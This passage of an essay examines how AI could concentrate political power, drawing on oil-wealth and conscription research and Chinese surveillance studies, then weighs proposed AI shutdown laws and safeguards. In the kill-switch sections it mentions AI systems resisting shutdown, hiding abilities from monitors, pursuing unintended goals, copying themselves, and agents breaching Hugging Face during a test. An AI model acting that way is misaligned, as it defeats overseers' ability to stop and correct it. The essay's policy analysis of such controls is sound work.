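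The pattern changed once governments had the oil money. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

They also found a flaw in the count of 53 states. Most of those states became more democratic over time, but states without oil made much more progress. Haber and Menaldo had looked only at countries with resources, so their count could not show whether those countries would have become democratic faster without them.

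Later work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. Lall used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data and found that oil harmed democracy, but only after the nationalisations. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses petroleum geology to isolate the effect of oil, because governments control how much they drill but not what lies underground. It also finds that oil impedes democracy, although oil doesn't lead to more coup attempts.

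If oil money lets rulers ignore the public, rulers should pay the public more attention when that money runs short. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, these countries scored about nine percentage points higher on a democracy index than the general trend among them would predict. For countries whose production peaked after 1980, the difference was about 13 points. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive.

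Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling the decline in oil the cause, because something else might have happened around the same time. But the peaks came in different years in different countries, so a single world event is unlikely to be the explanation. The producers also remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Some findings fit the idea of a political resource curse less well. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders more secure only where democracy was weak. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the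 Political Resource Curse* says that researchers still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

Oil money has probably helped dictators survive since about 1980, and has done much less damage to established democracies. This is only an analogy for AI, and it could mislead in either direction. A government with oil money can do without taxes, but it still needs people to staff its offices and police its streets. A heavily automated state could do without both its people's taxes and their labor, so the effect on them might be worse than anything in the oil data.

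However, oil did little detectable harm to democracy when private companies kept the profit. The comparison with oil therefore fits a government that owns its AI companies or taxes them heavily. If the companies kept most of the money, people would have more reason to worry about their power over the government, which none of these studies measures.

### When rulers stopped needing mass armies

Governments have also needed people to fight. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in war, because rulers then have to keep more people on their side. Swedish reformers had expressed the same idea in the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden extended the vote to most men in 1909, eight years after it introduced general conscription. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage,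 in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than other countries did. Governments that demanded so much from the rest of the population apparently had to ask more of the rich.

Military service and the right to vote have been only loosely linked. Prussia had compulsory service from 1814, yet until 1918 its state elections gave the votes of the rich far more weight than those of the poor. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after two years of conscription, but left out women under 30, including many who had worked in munitions factories.

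Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) uses suffrage records from around the world to offer a different explanation. He found that poorer people had mostly won the vote by fighting for it, and that parties later extended it to women as they competed for support. On this account, rulers shared power because they feared revolt, whether or not they needed soldiers. If so, AI that prevents revolts may threaten the vote more than AI that replaces infantry.

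The decline of mass armies is more relevant to automation than their growth. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways had made huge armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted, even though the United States had lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971 largely because 18-year-olds were fighting in Vietnam.

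So people can keep a right after the government loses one of its reasons for granting it. This finding applies to automated states better than most do, because technology did reduce the need for people. But it covers only fifty or sixty years, and both governments still depended on millions of workers and taxpayers. By then voters could also use their votes to protect their right to vote, which people under a dictatorship cannot do.

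### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence about AI itself comes from Chinese police use of facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this technology helps an authoritarian government suppress unrest, and whether suppressing unrest helps the companies that make the software.

The study used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats of boycotts. It then searched almost three million government contracts for those between security agencies and 7,837 facial-recognition firms. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang, was for a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

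Local agencies bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it. A simple comparison might therefore suggest that surveillance causes protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or rain affected whether it also occurred in a particular place. They estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce in each prefecture, then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where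 the police already had more AI.

One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. If favourable weather would otherwise have added eight incidents, it would have added about six. Where agencies had bought cameras along with the AI, the reduction was a half or more. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools. The last result makes it less likely that prefectures that adopted more modern technology were simply calmer.

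The evidence has weaknesses. The main result is significant at the 5% level in some versions of the analysis but only at the 10% level in others. The police also chose where to install AI, so they may have done something else in the same places that reduced unrest. The researchers could count only incidents that reached the news, but they argue that China doesn't usually censor reports of local unrest, and they found similar patterns for more and less sensitive incidents.

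Police departments that bought AI hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. Forethought's researchers fear that software will replace people who might have refused an order. The change in police hiring is only a small step in that direction, because people still have to arrest the protesters that cameras identify.

The companies also benefited. Within two years of its first security contract after local unrest, a typical firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half, and many were for commercial customers. Such firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another part of government, although very few firms in either group exported anything. The contracts probably helped by giving firms money and access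 to government data. If so, a government that buys AI to control people also funds improvements that can help it control them more effectively.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their findings should carry over to other authoritarian governments that have capable police and plenty of data, because those governments could use similar tools in the same way. The findings are weaker evidence about democracies, since the people in the study had no free national elections to lose. The study also measures what local governments bought but not what they conceded to protesters. A city might have installed cameras after a protest over unpaid wages and also made the employer pay, in which case the protesters still had some influence.

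### How many people control AI?

A ruler could use AI in this way even if no company dominated the industry. But rule by a tiny elite would be much easier if very few people owned the best systems and the machines that run them.

Measured by income, power is still fairly widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. This may be partly because large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Someone with enough AI labour might do work on that scale with a few hundred staff.

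Computing power is much less widely spread. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 of the machines used to train and run AI. Companies owned about 40% of the sample's computing power in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025, while universities and governments fell behind. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the total and China 15%. These shares are rough, because the sample covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power. The largest machine, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, contained about $7 billion of hardware, and the cost of the leading machines had been doubling every year, so few companies will be able to compete.

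A few companies also dominate sales of AI models, but their positions change quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. Menlo, which is an investor in Anthropic, put that company first with 40%, and estimated that OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years. This suggests that customers can still switch providers.

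Prices have also fallen fast. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the lowest price for using a model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which are free to download, lagged about four months behind the best models.

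How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the best systems become 5% more productive each month, the leader's systems will be about 22% more productive than a rival's, and the rival could make up for that by working a little harder. If productivity doubles each month, the leader's systems will be 16 times as productive. The lead may also be longer than it looks, because outsiders can only test models they have access to. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, and expects access to narrow further if models become more dangerous or competition weakens.

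Some developments could work against the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours suggests that developers might come to rely less on very large training runs and more on giving a model extra computing time to work on each question. More companies could then afford to compete. AI might also help citizens combine their views and keep watch on their governments. Nobody knows whether these effects would be strong enough to offset the cost of the machines.

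### One copy or a million

Cheap access to a model is different from owning the computing power to run millions of copies. Suppose a citizens' group and a large company use the same open-weight model, and an hour of its work costs $1. The group can spend $10,000 a month, which buys 10,000 hours, or the work of about 62 full-time staff. The company can spend $100 million a month, which buys the work of about 625,000.

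If the price then falls by 90%, the group has the equivalent of 620 staff and the company more than six million. Both can do ten times as much as before, but the company can still do 10,000 times as much as the group. Cheaper AI doesn't help the group at all if the company wants to outbid it for land, or to answer every argument it publishes with a thousand counterarguments.

Some tasks need only a limited amount of work, though. If 60 diligent analysts can read a city's accounts and find the missing money, it hardly matters that the city's supplier could hire 600,000. Cheap AI would help people most with these tasks, which include checking contracts, preparing lawsuits and understanding new laws. People would also need access to the accounts and a court that would hear the case.

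The group has another weakness if it rents its computing power, because the owner of a data centre can refuse to run the model even if anyone may copy it. The group could go elsewhere if there were many owners, but if there were only three, and all of them wanted contracts from the same government, it might have to rely on the few machines it could buy. To judge how widely people share control of AI, it would therefore be more useful to ask how much computing power they could still use if the largest owners turned them away than to count how many have a chatbot on their phones.

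### The staff who could still refuse

AI companies still need their employees, some of whom have objected to what the companies are doing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which is evidence that many people who build AI are willing to disagree publicly with their industry's course. But signing a letter gives employees no leverage over a company unless they might also stop work or leave.

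When a technology company's employees object to military work, the government can turn to other suppliers. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon was using AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies, among them Palantir, took over the work, and the Pentagon still relied on Maven in 2026. The Pentagon also found other suppliers after its break with Anthropic.

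OpenAI's staff had more success in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. They could force the board to give way because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. But they used this power to restore an executive whom the board had tried to check, while many of them were waiting to sell shares in the company. Employees can restrain a company's leaders but may prefer to side with them, especially when the employees own part of the business.

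Their leverage will also shrink if AI takes over AI research. 80,000 Hours warns that companies may replace more and more of their staff, until very few people direct an enormous AI workforce. Anthropic's figures suggest that this has begun with programming, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still fell short as researchers. While that remains true, a few hundred researchers who refused to work could seriously delay a project, so their employer would have a strong reason to automate their jobs first.

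## Who should hold the power to switch AI systems off?

As AI companies need fewer employees, fewer people inside them will be able to refuse to work on a dangerous project, and outsiders may want a way to stop it. In 2026, politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London proposed giving government a kill switch, a technical and legal arrangement for stopping an AI system quickly on order.

An arrangement that reduces one of the two dangers tends to make the other worse. Suppose 300 food wholesalers all rent the same model from one company. An official who discovers a dangerous fault can stop every copy with a single call to that company. The same official could use the same call to empty the shops of a rebellious city. If each wholesaler runs its own copy on its own machines, nobody has that power, but the official has to persuade 300 managers. Even if 95% of them switch off their copies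 the same day, 15 copies keep running.

How much those 15 copies matter depends on the fault. If the model orders too few vegetables, stopping 95% of the copies removes about 95% of the harm. But if any single copy could break into the electricity network, stopping 95% of them achieves very little. The case for giving somebody a central switch is therefore strongest when one copy could cause a disaster, but the switch must then reach every copy to prevent it.

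### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others through a hosted or similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

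Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps when it wrote the detailed rules, such as disabling a single ability or throttling the model, which means slowing it down or giving it less computing power.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of the required actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. Any of these would count as an incident if it happened outside structured testing:

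- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to obey the order while contesting it. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's income from the system.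 A company that earned $100 million a day might prefer to pay the fine rather than obey while it waited for the court.

The bill does much less for people who rely on the system. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to make companies move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The company would have to warn users after an order, as far as practicable. But the text before the U.S. House of Representatives neither requires hospitals to have a backup nor provides money for one. Only the company may petition against an order, and orders have no expiry date.

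By the time one of the triggers is met, ten people may already have died. The loss-of-control trigger, however, requires no damage. It includes a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in any high-stakes context. Language models sometimes misread instructions, so a determined secretary could probably find such an incident at any large AI company.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others.

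### Where the proposals stand

On 26 November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. A rival bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

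A bill from John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would also require a switch but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

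President Trump opposes the wider push for regulation. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he also described the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". He seems unlikely to welcome Lieu's bill, though these remarks were not specifically about it.

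Yet his own administration forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains in its announcement of the bill, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), that the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to do this. This is one of the better arguments for legislation, because a government without a proper shutdown law may improvise with powers meant for something else, which Congress will not have limited with shutdowns in mind.

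California has moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, but on 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order on AI safety. The order asked officials and outside experts for recommendations by 16 November but did not itself create a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. They recommended letting the state halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to block the state's order but would have to obey it in the meantime.

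On 23 November Governor Newsom of California said that his administration had drafted the AI safety legislation. He wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December, so they would have about two weeks to pass it.

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort shutdown power in September, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government rejected it within days. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Later that month, ministers restated their policy of having existing regulators oversee most AI systems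 where people use them, in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government is right that no British law can stop a model in Texas, but a shutdown power could still stop one from running a British waterworks, which was closer to what Clement-Jones intended.

### Why it is easier to stop training

In "The Closing Window" (August 2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that governments that may one day want to restrain AI should prepare to stop the training of dangerous models. He considers a finished model much harder to withdraw because copies may exist elsewhere.

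Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. Inspectors have a good chance of finding the big sites, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. To stop people from running a finished model, governments would have to track even small clusters.

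Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because a government that had deleted every copy would have no way to prove this to a rival. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers save many copies during training, on many different chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Restricting training is also easier on users than withdrawing a model they already use, which would force a hospital, for example, to change how it works that day. If a government bans a training run instead, the hospital can go on using the model it has, though it may miss out on a better one next year.

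The advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need fewer than 100 in a little over six years at the slowest of these rates, and in less than two years at the fastest. The $100 million threshold in H.R. 9917 has the same weakness, so the annual updates would matter a great deal.

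Barnett also rates how hard it would be to reverse each development that could deprive governments of the option of restraint. He rates dependence on AI, together with public support for it, as "difficult" to reverse. He rates further progress in training methods, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, as "almost impossible" to reverse. The distinction seems right. Nobody can make researchers forget a method or recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. People who depend on a system can build a substitute, as Britain's mobile operators did, and the public may turn against AI if it takes their jobs. But these ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a dependence that can be reversed over ten years can still prevent an immediate shutdown.

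Some of Barnett's recommendations would concentrate power. To keep chips easy to track, he wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres. This would make dangerous training easier to stop, but it would also leave a citizens' group or a small firm without computing if the few owners turned it away. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility may accept this drawback, but it is a major one for anybody more afraid of an elite.

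### What an official could do with a switch

Even within one country, no single switch can turn off every copy of an AI model. H.R. 9917 would not cover a company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines for its own use. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that California's experts admit that models already on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

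A sudden shutdown would also harm people who had done nothing wrong, as Nicolas Papernot warned, and some of them would be abroad. An American order could cut off a British clinic that had no vote in the United States and no right to petition against it. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers already gives those suppliers and their governments "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. Boost sells an alternative to them, but the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 supports his argument.

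Another risk is deliberate abuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "far more likely" to misuse the bill than to solve cyberattacks with it. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the bill required and stop competing on safety.

Thierer warns of misuse in general terms, and the wording of H.R. 9917 suggests how it might happen. An emergency order could require a company to cut off a single user whom the secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The secretary would have to point to an incident and keep the response proportionate. But suppose a newspaper did most of its research with AI, and an official who disliked its reporting had its access cut off two months before an election. The newspaper could not petition under the bill,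 the company might not petition on its behalf, and a court victory after the election would come too late.

An official could also favour one AI company by finding incidents only at its rivals. This is easier to believe after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which a judge found that officials had used a national security power to make an example of the company.

### Turning a system down first

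Throttling a model harms users less than switching it off, but experience with power grids shows that partial cuts can go badly as well as work well. When demand exceeds supply, grid operators disconnect some customers to keep the whole network from collapsing. During a severe freeze in February 2021, the Texas operator ordered cuts of about 20,000 megawatts. The grid had come within five minutes of a failure that could have lasted weeks, and the cuts prevented it.

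The cuts were still terrible for people on the circuits that were switched off. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, many for days, and the storm killed over 200 people. Some of the cuts also made the shortage worse by hitting gas facilities that fed the power stations, because nobody had registered those facilities as essential.

An AI company that had to halve its service would need a list, drawn up beforehand, of the customers who could not cope with the cut. Without one, it might slow a hospital's drug checks as much as a student's essay. Making the list would cost money, and every customer would want to be on it. Whoever chose the customers would also gain some power, so throttling helps more with dependence than with the concentration of power in an elite.

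Automatic limits avoid some of this favouritism, because everyone knows the rule in advance and no official can aim it at a critic. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. But a limit set at the wrong level can cause trouble. China introduced a similar system in January 2016 and dropped it after four days, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the market closed. An automatic limit on AI agents would need a lot of trial and error, preferably on systems that matter little.

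### How many people should have to agree?

Sharing the decision can reduce abuse without making a necessary shutdown less likely. Suppose three officials judge independently, and each supports a shutdown 90% of the time when it is needed and 10% of the time when it is not. If at least two must agree, they will approve a needed shutdown about 97% of the time and an unneeded one about 3% of the time.

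| Who must agree | Chance of a shutdown when it is needed | Chance when it is not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 90% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 3% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three to agree is better on both counts than trusting one. The advantage disappears if all three do what the same president wants. H.R. 9917 names three officials but requires only one of them to be in favour, and a president nominates all three and can dismiss them. A regulator answerable to the legislature, or a judge, would add more protection than another cabinet member.

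Sharing authority slows decisions. American securities law deals with this by putting a stronger check on bigger interventions. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days on its own authority. It can halt all trading for up to 90 days unless the president objects.

A shutdown law could copy this by letting one official stop a model for three days, after which the order would lapse unless a court renewed it. The government would then have to prove its case quickly, whereas under H.R. 9917 the company has to get the order overturned. Some dangerous systems might be switched back on too soon. But without a time limit, a company could wait months for a ruling, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, and few businesses would survive that long with their main product switched off.

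### Making a shutdown bearable

A fallback reduces both dangers. It makes a shutdown less disruptive, so officials can act on a weaker warning. It also makes the switch less useful for coercion, because threatening to cut people off achieves little if they can manage without the system.

As aircraft moved to satellite navigation, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to retire many of its old radio beacons but keep several hundred, so that a pilot who loses the satellite signal almost anywhere over the mainland should be able to find an airport within 100 nautical miles and land without it. The beacons cost money to maintain and few pilots need them on most days, but the network is affordable because it only has to get aircraft down safely. A food wholesaler could plan its backup in the same way, covering bread, milk and baby food instead of its full range.

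A fallback must not fail for the same reason as the main system. Texas had generators that could restart the grid after a total blackout, but The Wall Street Journal reported that nine of the 13 main ones had trouble during the freeze. A hospital whose backup model ran in the same data centre as its usual one would take a similar risk.

Buying from several suppliers should help, and aircraft makers have long done something like it. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, from different manufacturers and with different software. But in 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that programmers had written independently for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than would happen by chance.

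AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so their models may share even more faults. A second supplier therefore protects customers better against a company that goes bankrupt or turns hostile than against a flaw in the technology. Using a second supplier also requires extra contracts and testing and, as Thinh Nguyen warned, gives a rogue agent somewhere else to go.

Keeping people in practice costs more, because somebody has to pay their wages. To fly passengers, an American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, though these can be in a simulator. That is a small amount of practice, and in the simulation by Park, Kim and Han, even doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved less than a third of full competence. But human work also protects people against an elite in a way that a backup machine does not, because an official who still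 decides one benefit claim in five by hand is likely to notice when the machine's decisions look wrong, and is still there to refuse an unlawful order.

These measures are worth little until somebody tests them. American stock exchanges and their most important members have to test their backup systems together every year. Electricity companies in North America have rehearsed their response to attacks on the grid every two years since 2011, but they leave the power on, so they learn more about their plans than about their equipment. Netflix goes further by shutting down some of its own servers at random during working hours. It can take that risk because the worst likely outcome is an interruption to someone's viewing.

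AI companies and their customers need separate shutdown drills. Al Bayan reports that California's experts want independent testers to check regularly that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. These tests would show whether the model stops, but not whether a hospital that relies on it can cope without it.

Customers would have to work without the model for a day to find out how well they could cope with a shutdown. A firm that held four of these drills a year and lost 30% of its output on each day would lose about half a per cent of its annual output. Hospitals would have to start with work that could be delayed without harm. Publishing the results in full might be unwise, since a vindictive official could learn from them which customers a shutdown would hurt most.
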